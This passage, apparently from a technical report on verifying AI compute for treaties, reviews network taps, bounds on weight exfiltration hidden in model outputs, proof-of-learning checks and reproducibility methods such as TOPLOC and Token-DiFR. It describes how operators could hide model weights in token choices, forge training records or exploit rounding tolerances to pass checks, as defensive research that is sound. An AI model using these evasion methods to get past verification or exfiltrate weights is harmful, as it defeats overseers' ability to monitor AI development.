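*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that a site with 200,000 GPUs would need about 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers, the modules that convert between electrical signals and light. This estimate allows for a hundred times more traffic than inference alone would produce. The parts would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 per cent of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1. Securing the building against hidden connections would cost extra.

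These figures describe a design that nobody has yet tested as a whole. The team's Python simulation handled 39 megabits per second, several thousand times too slow for the cluster in the example. Faster versions of the parts exist. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA taps to record trading. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months with one inference server, one gateway and one verification server. Security specialists would then have to try to defeat it.

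### How much an answer can hide

Cleaning the packets doesn't change the model's answers, which are the largest remaining channel for hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies the risk that an attacker who controls an inference server hides a model's weights in its ordinary output. A language model picks each token partly at random, so an observer can't easily tell whether an unusual word is chance or a signal. But if the verifier knows the seed that starts the random number generator, the choice becomes nearly deterministic, and re-running the model leaves very few tokens that an honest server could have produced.

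An operator can still hide a small amount of information in the outputs because chips can round numbers slightly differently. Cankaya and colleagues use results from Rinberg and colleagues to derive a limit of about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token, compared with about 17 bits if nobody checks. At that limit, 200,000 GPUs at full load could still leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The calculation assumes that the operator controls every answer. Faked hardware failures could carry only about a thousand bits a day.

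Whether 0.1 bits per token is low enough depends on what the verifier wants to rule out. Cankaya estimates that an operator would need between 1.6 and 3.2 megabits per second to smuggle out undeclared answers equal to 0.1 per cent of a 100,000-GPU cluster's output. At the throughput assumed in that estimate, 0.1 bits per token would provide 10 megabits per second. A tap combined with this form of re-running therefore can't exclude hidden inference on that scale, and the remedy is to make the re-run match the original more exactly.

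*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a way to measure this leftover freedom. Each compute node can communicate only through a verifier-controlled interlock that records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The verifier then picks an output at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well.

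Information theory offers a natural way to score the prediction. If the permitted computation gives a token the probability *q*, the token contains

*unexplained information* = −log₂ *q* bits

A token that the computation predicts with certainty cannot carry any hidden information. A token with a predicted probability of 93 per cent can carry about 0.1 bits, and one with a probability of 50 per cent can carry one bit. The verifier can average this capacity over the sampled outputs and multiply by the number of tokens per second to estimate how fast results of undeclared work could leave.

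A sample average can miss a few outputs that are full of hidden data, but the error is limited. If 3,200 challenges turn up no such output, these outputs probably make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total. At 17 bits per token, they would add at most 0.017 bits to the average token if the records are of similar size, well below the 0.1 bits that rounding already allows.

This approach suits ordinary hardware because it doesn't need a perfect match. An older chip that rounds unpredictably would get a worse score, and the verifier could decide whether the resulting limit was still acceptable. The proposal includes three ways to protect secrets during the check: the operator recomputes inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier recomputes inside one that the operator controls, or the operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof. It also sketches a plan for a prototype.

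### Outer links or links between chips

A limit on outgoing information makes it harder to benefit from undeclared work, but the work itself can still take place. An operator could train a model and leave it inside the cluster, or send out only a short result. Taps on the internal networks could reveal some of this. Cankaya compares three places to put them:

| Place | What the tap observes | How much it can record | Cost of parts, as a share of the data centre |
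|---|---|---|---|
| Outer links | Prompts, answers and administrators' commands | Hashes of everything | Up to about 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Datasets and models as they load, and saved copies of a model in training | Probably hashes of everything | 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between groups of chips | Intermediate values of a computation | A random sample | 0.2–1.5% |

The volume of traffic explains the difference. When serving language models, a group of 256 H100s exchanges less than one gigabit per second with the outside world, while the network connecting it to other groups can carry about 205,000 gigabits per second. Baker and colleagues estimate that even a tap on a single server could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds.

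Cankaya would therefore put a splitter on every fibre between the groups but record only one fibre at a time. An optical switch would pick the fibre at random, and the operator couldn't predict which one. The parts would cost about $25,000 per group and record 0.01 per cent of the traffic. Even a small sample can be informative, because a single block of gradients (the corrections that training computes for the weights) depends on one or more whole batches of training data. Chips that train one model together across several groups have to exchange gradients, so a hidden run of this kind would be open to sampling for as long as it lasted.

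Hashes are less useful for these internal values because a re-run that differs only in the last digit has a completely different hash, and because there is far too much internal traffic for the operator to store. The tap might have to keep the sampled values themselves, which would need strong protection because they could reveal trade secrets.

The verifier also has to work out what the recorded values mean. The operator could label each transfer with its job and training step, and a neutral cluster could re-run that step and compare the result with the sample. Baker and colleagues consider the full problem unsolved because nobody has shown how to confirm from such recordings that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. For now, internal taps look more useful as an additional check on outer taps than as a replacement for them.

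### Traffic that taps miss

Taps outside a server or rack miss the traffic that stays inside it. Chips in the same server usually communicate over copper, where optical splitters don't work. Recording that traffic requires either a copper tap that reads the electrical signal and sends it on, or a network switch with a built-in way to copy the data. Cankaya expects either option to be expensive, to need the vendor's cooperation and to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

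This blind spot is growing. NVIDIA's newer racks connect 72 GPUs by copper, and Cankaya thinks a planned rack with 576 could train what now counts as a frontier model without using an outside link. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 chips, so taps placed only between pods could miss an entire training run. An H100 server typically has eight GPUs, so a large run on an older cluster has to send much more of its traffic over links that a verifier might be able to tap.

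Taps on the known cables also miss traffic on undeclared ones, so inspectors have to search for other connections, including wireless ones. Cankaya reviewed laboratory demonstrations of signals leaking from computers that had no network connection and found that the fastest radio method reached about 1,000 bits per second at three metres and 100 at seven. That is far too slow to copy a model, and jamming would suppress the signal further, but it might be enough to send a very short result.

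None of these proposals limits what the operator can send into the cluster. Customers' prompts can contain anything, so instructions for undeclared work could arrive among them. The outer tap would hash those prompts, but the verifier might not recognise the instructions.

### Retrofitting an older network

The outer tap is the easiest to add, since it doesn't depend on the chips behind it. The verifier first needs a map of every path out of the cluster. Some sites keep customer traffic, storage and communication between chips on separate networks, but others send several of these through the same switches, where the verifier may have to tap more links to be sure that no traffic bypasses the taps. The tap also has to be reliable, because a failure would cut off the chips behind it, and Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs can earn about $100,000 a day.

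The type of fibre determines how easily an operator can tap a cluster's internal links. Single-mode fibre usually has enough signal to spare for a splitter that diverts 5 or 10 per cent of the light. Many existing clusters use multimode fibre for short distances because its transceivers are cheaper. On these links, a splitter leaves too little signal margin with standard cabling, and no suitable amplifier exists for the diverted light. The operator would have to replace the fibre and transceivers on at least one stage of the network. For the links between chips, Cankaya estimates that this would cost about 1 per cent of the data centre's total cost, compared with 0.1 per cent if the operator chooses the right parts when building it.

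Worn equipment has less light to spare for a tap because lasers weaken over the years. Cankaya cites Meta's measurements of its own data centres, which show that received light also varies widely from link to link. Even a splitter that diverts 10 per cent of the light would noticeably increase failures across a large fleet. An old cluster might have to use 5 per cent splitters, which need more sensitive receivers on the tap.

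A shortage of optical switches could delay a worldwide programme. Cankaya estimates the global stock of AI chips at about 15 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 58,600 groups of 256. Giving each group one switch would take more than the 50,000 that forecasters expect the industry to produce per year by 2029. (Cankaya's published totals are nearly seven times higher and appear to correspond to the 100 million H100 equivalents projected for 2027.) The suggested order is to tap outer links first, add storage links over some months or a year, and add links between chips over several years.

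Older accelerators have one advantage, which is that their recorded traffic is usually readable later. On the newest NVIDIA systems, hardware enclaves can encrypt traffic with keys that even the operator never sees, which would leave the recorded data unreadable. Most older clusters send their internal traffic unencrypted, and where software encrypts it, the operator can usually keep the keys and give them to the neutral cluster after the session ends.

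## Re-running samples of declared training

Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training so they can resume after a crash. Each saved copy, or checkpoint, follows from the one before it through a fixed series of steps. A verifier with two consecutive checkpoints and the data used between them can therefore repeat that part of the training and check whether it produces the second checkpoint.

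Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, built a protocol on this idea. They wanted to help a company prove that it had trained a disputed model, and to check work that a model's owner sends to untrusted machines. Adapted to an audit with a neutral cluster, the procedure is:

1. Before training, the operator gives the verifier hashes of the training data, the program, its settings and the random seeds.
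2. During training, the operator saves a checkpoint every *k* steps and hands over a hash of it, along with a hash of the list of data used since the last one.
3. After training, the verifier picks some of the segments between neighbouring checkpoints.
4. The operator sends the files for those segments to the neutral cluster, which checks them against the hashes, loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the *k* steps.
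5. The segment passes if the result is close enough to the later checkpoint on record.

Older chips can't record the weight fingerprints that Shavit proposed, but a tap on a cluster's links to storage could hash each checkpoint as the cluster saves it.

The result only has to be close because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on a small image classifier, expressing the error as a percentage of the distance between the weights of two independently trained models. Repeating a single training step gave an error of 0.1 per cent. The error rose to 96 per cent when they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same data order, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. With checkpoints about once per pass through the data, the error stayed well below that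 level. Segments therefore have to be short, and the verifier has to set a tolerance that accepts rounding differences but little else.

### What a sample of 30 segments can find

Suppose the operator divides a run into 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 30 of them. This costs 3 per cent of the original training compute. The sampling formula from the previous section gives the chance of finding at least one false segment:

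| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 100 | 96% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

For the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model trained on A100s, re-running one segment takes about 4,500 chip-hours at an MFU of 50 per cent. The 30 segments take about 135,000 chip-hours, or eight weeks on a neutral cluster of 100 A100s. The operator also has to store all 1,000 checkpoints, including the state of the optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into updates. With the common optimiser Adam, this state is twice the size of the weights, so a checkpoint in 32-bit numbers takes up about 1.2 terabytes and the full set 1.2 petabytes.

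The importance of a single false segment depends on what it conceals. If the operator merely invented the work in that segment, it can explain away 4,500 chip-hours, or 0.1 per cent of the run. But if the false segment joins two different runs, the model may have had any amount of earlier training that doesn't appear in the record. The verifier would have to repeat 900 of the 1,000 segments to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the false one by random sampling, so it needs other ways to check the record as a whole.

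### Fixing the start and the data order

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that operators could forge the records of early schemes with much less computation than real training requires. They concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theory of how neural networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also lists robust, scalable proof-of-learning as an unsolved problem. The defences below make forgery harder but do not rule it out.

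Jia and colleagues had the verifier repeat only the training segments with the largest weight changes, since honest training tends to proceed in small updates. Fang and colleagues found that an operator who knows this rule can influence which segments the verifier checks, so the verifier has to choose at least part of the sample at random. The verifier also has to set the checkpoint spacing and the tolerance itself.

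The problem is harder under a treaty because an operator hiding a forbidden run might be willing to pay twice the cost of real training to forge a record, and it has the true record to work from. Someone who steals a model and claims to have trained it gains nothing if the forgery costs more than real training. Shavit called the stricter treaty problem proof-of-training-transcript and proposed judging a solution by how long the verifier needs to check a record and how long an operator would need to forge one.

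Shavit suggested starting every run from weights produced by a public random number generator and a short seed. The verifier can then regenerate the starting weights, and the operator can't report one long run as several short ones that each continue where the last ended. The operator should also commit to its data and settings before training, when it doesn't yet know what weights will result. The verifier doesn't have to reveal all its tests in advance, much as the IAEA keeps some of its detection methods secret.

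Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, combined these ideas. They defined a proof-of-training-data as a protocol that lets an operator convince a verifier which data produced a model's weights. In their version, the data itself determines the seed:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₐ), *r*)

Here *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the items of training data, and *r* is a number the operator picks so that it can run more than one experiment on the same data. The seed *s* fixes both the starting weights and the order in which the program uses the data. Changing a single letter in one document changes both completely. The operator therefore has to settle the data before it knows when each item will come up, so it can't tailor an item to a particular moment in the run.

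This makes it hard to find a second dataset that would produce the same model through honest training. Choi and colleagues support that claim with an informal argument, not a proof. The argument relies on large networks reaching very different final weights depending on their initial weights, which isn't true of simple linear models.

Many training runs continue from an existing model instead of starting from random weights. Jia and colleagues would require a separate proof for that earlier model, and for any model it came from. An operator that started from someone else's published model won't have the training records needed for that proof. For compute accounting, it may be enough to check that the starting weights match the published file, since the operator's chips didn't do the earlier training.

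### Checking the program and the data

The neutral cluster repeats a segment with the operator's own program, so a match shows only that this program turns one checkpoint into the next. A program that copied the next checkpoint from a hidden file, without doing any training, would also pass. The verifier therefore has to restrict what the program may do. Jia and colleagues would accept only training algorithms and starting procedures from a published list. The standard code structure described earlier has a similar purpose. The neutral cluster can also run the program with access only to the committed files.

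The data also needs checking, because an operator could fill part of its dataset with meaningless text or strings of numbers, and the program would process them like any other text. According to Baker and colleagues, one of the main open research problems is how to test for code and data designed to deceive partial re-execution. Until such tests exist, people or AI systems on the neutral cluster may have to read samples of the code and data.

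### Tests cheap enough for every segment

Choi and colleagues also found a way to check a segment without repeating it. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than text it has never seen. They measured this with the loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts worse:

*memorisation of an item* = *average loss on held-out data* − *loss on the item*

Held-out data is data that the operator does not train on. In experiments, memorisation of a segment's data was on average highest at the checkpoint right after that segment and then faded. If the record is true, memorisation of a segment's data should therefore jump between the checkpoint before the segment and the one after it.

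To test the data order, the verifier samples items from a segment and counts how many have a larger jump than the median item in the whole dataset. If the order is false, about half should, and the chance that 65 or more out of 100 do is only about 0.2 per cent.

A related test estimates how much of the declared data the operator left out. The verifier notes which jumps would fall in the lowest tenth for held-out data and calculates

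*upper limit on missing data* = *share of declared items in that range* / *share of held-out items in that range*

By definition, 10 per cent of held-out items are in the range. If 1 per cent of the items the model trained on also fall in it, an honest segment scores 0.1. If the operator skipped half the data, the share of declared items in the range rises to 5.5 per cent and the score to 0.55. The verifier can use high scores to choose which segments to re-run, though a high score doesn't prove that data is missing.

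This test is especially relevant to compute accounting because an operator that claims to have trained on twice as much data as it used can explain twice as many chip-hours.

For the main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run had 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000. They then altered the records in several ways:

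| Fault in the record | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data before the join |
| Checkpoints that didn't come from training | The memorisation test, with 1% of the data |
| Undeclared extra data in one segment | A jump in the weights, confirmed by repeating the segment |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data left out | The missing-data test, with 1% of the data |

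The memorisation test failed to detect extra data because the verifier can't test items it doesn't know about. Re-running the segment did detect it, whether the operator had added 50 per cent more data from web text or only 5 per cent more from computer code. If the operator adds data throughout the run, a random sample of segments should find some of it, but the protocol would miss a modest amount added to only a few segments. This gap may be tolerable for accounting, because a modest addition uses little compute, but enforcing a ban on certain kinds of data would need a stronger test.

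If the verifier samples 1 per cent of the data, the new tests take 1.3 per cent as much compute as the training run. The verifier calculates the loss four times for each sampled item, and each calculation takes about a third as much compute as training on the item (4 × 1% × 1/3). In the example with 1,000 segments, testing all of them and repeating 30 would take 4.3 per cent. If the tests also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest segments, repeating those ten would take another 1 per cent.

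It is unclear how well these results carry over to the largest models, because all the models tested are far smaller than those a treaty would cover. Choi and colleagues also tested published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to one billion parameters. The missing-data test gave a poor estimate for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, but worked for those with 410 million and one billion. Memorisation generally became clearer as models grew, which is encouraging, but it was weaker near the end of training, when the updates are smaller.

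### Refereed delegation

So far the verifier has needed machines that can repeat a whole segment. With refereed delegation, two parties repeat the same job, and if their results differ, a referee with very little computing power can work out which one is wrong. Canetti and colleagues developed the method for ordinary programs in 2013, and *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to neural networks.

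Suppose two parties each repeat 8,000 training steps from the same checkpoint, hash their weights every 400 steps and end up with different models. The referee compares the hashes and finds the first pair that differs. Both parties then repeat the 400 steps before that pair, hashing every 20 steps. Finally, they repeat the 20 steps in which their new hashes first diverge, hashing after each step. Each party has repeated an additional 420 steps, about 5 per cent of the job, and the referee knows exactly which step they disagree about.

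A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, and both parties hash the inputs and outputs of each. To narrow the dispute further, the referee finds the first operation where their records differ. If the parties disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the agreed model design. If they disagree about an input, it traces that input back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation, where their records still match. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee performs that one operation itself. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

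The referee always identifies the correct result if at least one party is honest, but it may accept a false one if both are dishonest. Under a treaty, the two states could each bring a machine to the neutral cluster, and both machines would repeat the sampled segments. The states would need to trust only a referee simple enough for both to inspect, not each other's chips.

The main difficulty is that two honest machines must produce exactly the same numbers, or the referee will blame one of them for a rounding difference. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. With it, training a language model with one billion parameters took 67 per cent longer on an A100 and 374 per cent longer on a T4, an older GPU with less memory. The library works only on single GPUs and in FP32, which is much slower than the usual training formats. It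 is far from supporting a large training run, but it might be useful for checking small pieces of one.

Choi and colleagues suggest a similar approach without a second party, in which the operator repeats a segment on its own cluster and saves checkpoints closer together. The verifier can then repeat a much shorter piece, but has no independent record to show which piece is false. If the operator divides the segment into 20 pieces and one is false, a single random check has only a 5 per cent chance of finding it, so the verifier would have to rely mainly on the tests that need little compute.

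### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from the attempts that did well. These attempts are the training data, and the model produces them during training, so the operator can't commit to the data beforehand. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

They do describe an extension for data that arrives in large batches, where each new batch determines a new seed. Some reinforcement learning might fit this pattern. The model would generate a batch of attempts, and the operator would hand over a hash of the batch before training on it. Each batch would have to be large enough that the operator couldn't search through the possible orders for a convenient one.

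The verifier would also need to check where the attempts came from. It could load the checkpoint that supposedly produced them and generate a few again with the recorded seed. It could also rerun automatic tests to check their scores, but it couldn't reproduce human ratings or replies from outside services. For those, it would have to rely on records such as the hashes from the outer network tap.

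The operator also has to keep the attempts it didn't use. If the model trains on only a quarter of the tokens it generates, generating the rejected ones takes 43 per cent of the operations, by the same rule of thumb as before. Without records of them, an honest operator couldn't account for that compute.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model picks, and the results may then differ by much more than the original rounding difference. A tolerance wide enough to allow for this could also let false segments pass.

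The operator could address this by recording which experts the model picked. The neutral cluster would follow the recorded choices when it repeats the segment and check that each was the best option or nearly tied with it. For a model that picks eight of 256 experts in each of 60 layers, the record would take 480 bytes per token. A segment of 4.2 billion tokens would need about two terabytes, more than the checkpoint in the earlier example but still manageable. The neutral cluster might also have to group the tokens as the original run did, because some of these models limit how many tokens an expert can take at once.

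### Runs whose hardware no longer exists

An operator may have replaced its chips by the time a verifier asks about an old run. Choi and colleagues note that the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce the training, though the results need not match exactly. Shavit expects that maintaining compatible clusters will be difficult. A smaller cluster can often reproduce the training more slowly, provided the model fits in its memory.

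Different chips can sometimes produce identical results if the operator plans for it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models in higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results and recorded how they rounded the doubtful cases. They could then reproduce the training exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. But their largest model had only 117 million parameters. Arun and colleagues report that for a model with 1.5 billion, the rounding records take up 18 megabytes per training step. The method also can't help with a run that has already finished, because the operator has to use it from the start.

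For existing runs, the verifier has to accept a less exact match on newer chips, and it needs to know how large a difference is normal. It is best to measure this before the operator retires the old cluster. The verifier could pick a few segments, have the operator repeat them on the old machines and the neutral cluster repeat them on newer ones, and keep the results for comparison. If the old machines are already gone, the verifier can still use the memorisation tests, which only require running the saved checkpoints on samples of the declared data.

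## Comparing results when chips round numbers differently

When a neutral cluster re-runs an honest operator's work, it often gets slightly different numbers. A dishonest operator can therefore blame a real discrepancy on rounding. The verifier can either make both machines produce identical results or measure how much honest results vary and question anything outside that range.

### Why the order of additions matters

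A chip stores each number with a fixed count of binary digits and rounds off whatever doesn't fit. In FP32, the numbers around 100 million are eight apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. The answer to a sum can therefore depend on the order of the steps:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

BF16, the usual format for large models, is much coarser. In BF16, 256 + 1 is still 256.

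Multiplying two large matrices means adding up thousands of products for every entry in the result. A GPU divides these sums among many threads, which are streams of instructions running at the same time, and then combines the partial sums. Several things can change the order:

- Thread scheduling: threads finish at slightly different times, and some programs add the partial sums as they arrive.
- Batch size: an inference server handles many requests together, and the number of requests affects how it divides the work.
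- Kernel choice: a kernel is the GPU program for one operation, and two kernels for the same operation may add in different orders.
- Chip generation: GPUs differ in their number of processing units and the size of their caches, so software splits the same multiplication differently on each.
- Parallel layout: if several GPUs share one layer of a model, their number determines how many partial sums there are to combine.

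These differences are tiny at first, but they can change a model's answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token, and produced 80 different answers. Srivastava and colleagues found a similar problem in training. They trained the same models on three types of GPU with identical software, random seeds and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on the same type gave identical results, but the weights from different types drifted further apart as training went on.

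### Exact results on one type of chip

Exact agreement is easiest if the operator and the neutral cluster use the same type of GPU. For inference, developers have written batch-invariant kernels, which give the same result whatever the batch size. Karvonen and colleagues point out that with these kernels and the same model, software and type of chip, the verifier only has to check whether the outputs are equal.

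Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured what determinism costs in training. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s, with ordinary kernels and then with deterministic ones:

| Length of each text (tokens) | Ordinary training step | Deterministic training step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
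| 2,048 | 532 ms | 540 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999 ms | 1,038 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,130 ms | 1,222 ms | 8.2% |

The overhead of deterministic computation grows with the length of the text because most of it comes from the backward pass of attention, where the deterministic kernel makes groups of threads add their results one after another. Matrix multiplications account for only about 0.8 per cent.

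The verifier has to allow for this slowdown. At 8.2 per cent, it lowers an MFU of 50 per cent to about 46 per cent. If the verifier still assumed 50 per cent, roughly 8 per cent of the time the operator spent on honest training would look unexplained.

Determinism can slow down computation much more when the GPUs in a server split each layer's matrices between them, which is called tensor parallelism, because they then have to add up their partial results at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fastest way of doing this was not deterministic for transfers above 128 megabytes. Two other settings were deterministic, but one lost 64 per cent of the bandwidth between the GPUs and the other lost 89 per cent. They consider the setting with the 89 per cent loss unusable and estimate that the other could add 6 to 10 per cent to the time for a training step. A kernel written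 for deterministic addition might avoid most of the loss. Additions between servers were already deterministic in their test with two servers.

These figures all come from recent NVIDIA hardware and depend partly on how its network switches add numbers, so an older cluster would need its own measurements. Integer arithmetic would avoid the rounding differences because integers give the same total in any order, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no frontier model has yet been pre-trained entirely in INT8.

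### Exact results across GPU types

An operator with several generations of GPU, or a neutral cluster with different chips, needs a method that also works across chip types. RepOps, a library that Arun and colleagues wrote for settling disputes between two machines, fixes the order of the additions within each entry of a matrix product. The entries don't depend on each other, so a GPU can still compute them in any order or all at once.

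This is reasonably efficient for large matrices, which have enough entries to use the whole GPU, but small ones take about three times as long as usual. Inference with a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 58 per cent longer on an A100 and 218 per cent longer on a T4. Inference with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took 98 per cent longer on an A100 with more memory.

Such a slowdown would matter little to the neutral cluster, which only repeats samples. But the operator's original run has to use the same fixed order for the results to match, and a 58 per cent slowdown on all its work would take away more than a third of its capacity. RepOps also needs chips that follow the same arithmetic standard. NVIDIA's GPUs generally do so in FP32, but support is less widespread in FP16, which is one reason the library doesn't yet cover the faster formats.

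The rounding method of Srivastava and colleagues runs the calculation in FP64 and rounds the intermediate results to FP32, without changing the order of the additions. FP64 has many more digits than FP32, so the rounding usually removes any difference between two GPUs. Two GPUs can still round a value differently if it is close to the halfway point between two FP32 numbers, just as 2.4999 and 2.5001 round to different whole numbers. The operator records which way it rounded such values, and the checker copies that choice when its own result is also close to the halfway point.

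In their tests, this made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and checking 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, the rounding records took up about 20 megabytes per training step, or 18 with slightly coarser rounding. (Arun and colleagues give the 18-megabyte figure for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it was originally measured on the smaller one.) Almost all of these records were unnecessary, because the checker had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones. Rounding to 27 bits instead of 32 removed the need for corrections in these tests. It had little effect on the model's performance but made training take longer.

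Copying the operator's choices also gives the operator some influence over the result. With *n* doubtful values, it could in principle choose among 2^*n* slightly different models. But all of them would come from the declared data and settings. Srivastava and colleagues also found that rounding changed a model much less than shuffling its training data did. This hardly matters for compute accounting, because each of those models takes the same amount of computation.

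### Checking activations

A verifier that can't get exact agreement can accept small differences and test whether they look like rounding. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this for inference by comparing activations from the model's last layer.

Keeping all of these activations would take 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens an eight-billion-parameter model generates. TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest values and packs them into 258 bytes. Large values are the most reliable because rounding affects them least. Many of the smallest values come from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which magnifies any rounding error.

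To check a record, the verifier runs the declared model over the whole recorded text and compares its own activations with the 128 stored values. Each value consists of an exponent, which gives its approximate size, and a mantissa, which holds the remaining digits. A record fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas are too far apart where the exponents agree. These were the most extreme results:

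| Comparison | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on A100s and RTX 4090s, a consumer GPU | At most 20 |
| Same model with different attention kernels | At most 28 |
| Altered prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes. But they chose the thresholds partly from the same measurements, and the GPU comparison used only 400 prompts for each of three models, so rare errors could still occur.

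Changes in number format are harder to detect. TOPLOC could distinguish BF16 from FP32, but the margin between BF16 and FP8, an 8-bit format, was small. Ong and colleagues think that distinguishing FP8 from BF16 may require both sides to use the same chips and attention software. This is a serious limitation for compute accounting, because on chips with fast 8-bit arithmetic, an operator could declare BF16, run the model in 8 bits and save a lot of time. Small changes to a prompt and slight additional training are also difficult to detect.

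Matching activations also show only that the declared model processed the text, not that it generated the text. According to Karvonen and colleagues, processing finished text has three to five times the throughput of generating it. An operator that obtained the text with less compute could therefore claim more chip-hours than it used.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a decentralised reinforcement learning run that used TOPLOC to check training text generated by untrusted computers. Checking a batch was up to 100 times faster than generating it. Contributors didn't know which batches the validators would check, and they earned rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. The validators also checked separately how the computers had picked their tokens. The run is encouraging evidence that TOPLOC works outside a laboratory, but a state hiding a forbidden project would put far more effort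 into passing the checks than someone trying to earn a reward.

### Checking the tokens

Karvonen and colleagues developed a test called Token-DiFR that also covers the choice of tokens. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed, it can recreate the noise, so any disagreement must come from the scores. For each position in the text, the verifier calculates

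*gap* = *highest total* − *total of the operator's token*

using its own totals for both. The gap is zero if it would have picked the same token, which happened more than 98 per cent of the time in honest runs. Rounding can tip the choice between two tokens that are almost tied, but the gap is then usually small. The verifier always continues from the operator's recorded text, so one different token doesn't spoil the comparison for the next. It then averages the gaps over many tokens and limits the influence of extreme values.

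Karvonen and colleagues tested this on A100s and H200s with three models, using about a million tokens per setting. The table gives detection scores for the hardest model, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect detection. The test was allowed to flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches.

| Tokens checked together | Wrong seed | Weights in 4 bits | Cache in 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
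|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The test missed the change in temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, because honest results from A100s and H200s already differed too much. On an A100 run honestly, 1 per cent of this model's tokens had a gap above 0.61, compared with 0.52 on an H200 with the 8-bit cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. When both sides used the same type of GPU, parallel layout and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. The two smaller models gave almost the same results on both types of GPU.

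A slightly different sampling temperature doesn't save any computation, so failing to detect it doesn't make the compute accounts less accurate. Number formats matter much more, and Token-DiFR detects 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens.

The test judges a whole batch, so averaging could hide a few false answers. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that affected 1 per cent of the tokens, and plain averaging missed its mildest form in the Qwen model. Counting only the largest gaps detected that form with 10,000 tokens. They have not tested speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. The operator would have to record how it arrived at each token to make speculative decoding checkable.

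A false alarm rate of 1 per cent is too high to support an accusation. If the verifier made 3,200 challenges, an honest operator would fail about 32 of them. The verifier should therefore respond to a failed batch by checking more tokens. Repeated checks create more chances for a false alarm, and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) discusses statistical methods that limit the overall false alarm rate however often the verifier looks at new evidence.

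Comparing activations takes far fewer tokens. In Activation-DiFR, a companion method, the operator and verifier use the same random projection to compress their activations into short lists of numbers, and the verifier measures the distance between the two lists. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights in most cases. But the operator has to store much more data when the two sides use different GPUs. Detecting the 8-bit cache with a score of 0.999 took 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s, but 7.25 bytes when the operator used A100s and the verifier used H200s. For the earlier example of a cluster with 100,000 GPUs, 7.25 bytes per token comes to about 46 petabytes a year, less than 4 per cent of the traffic data the operator would already have to keep.

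### What a tolerance lets through

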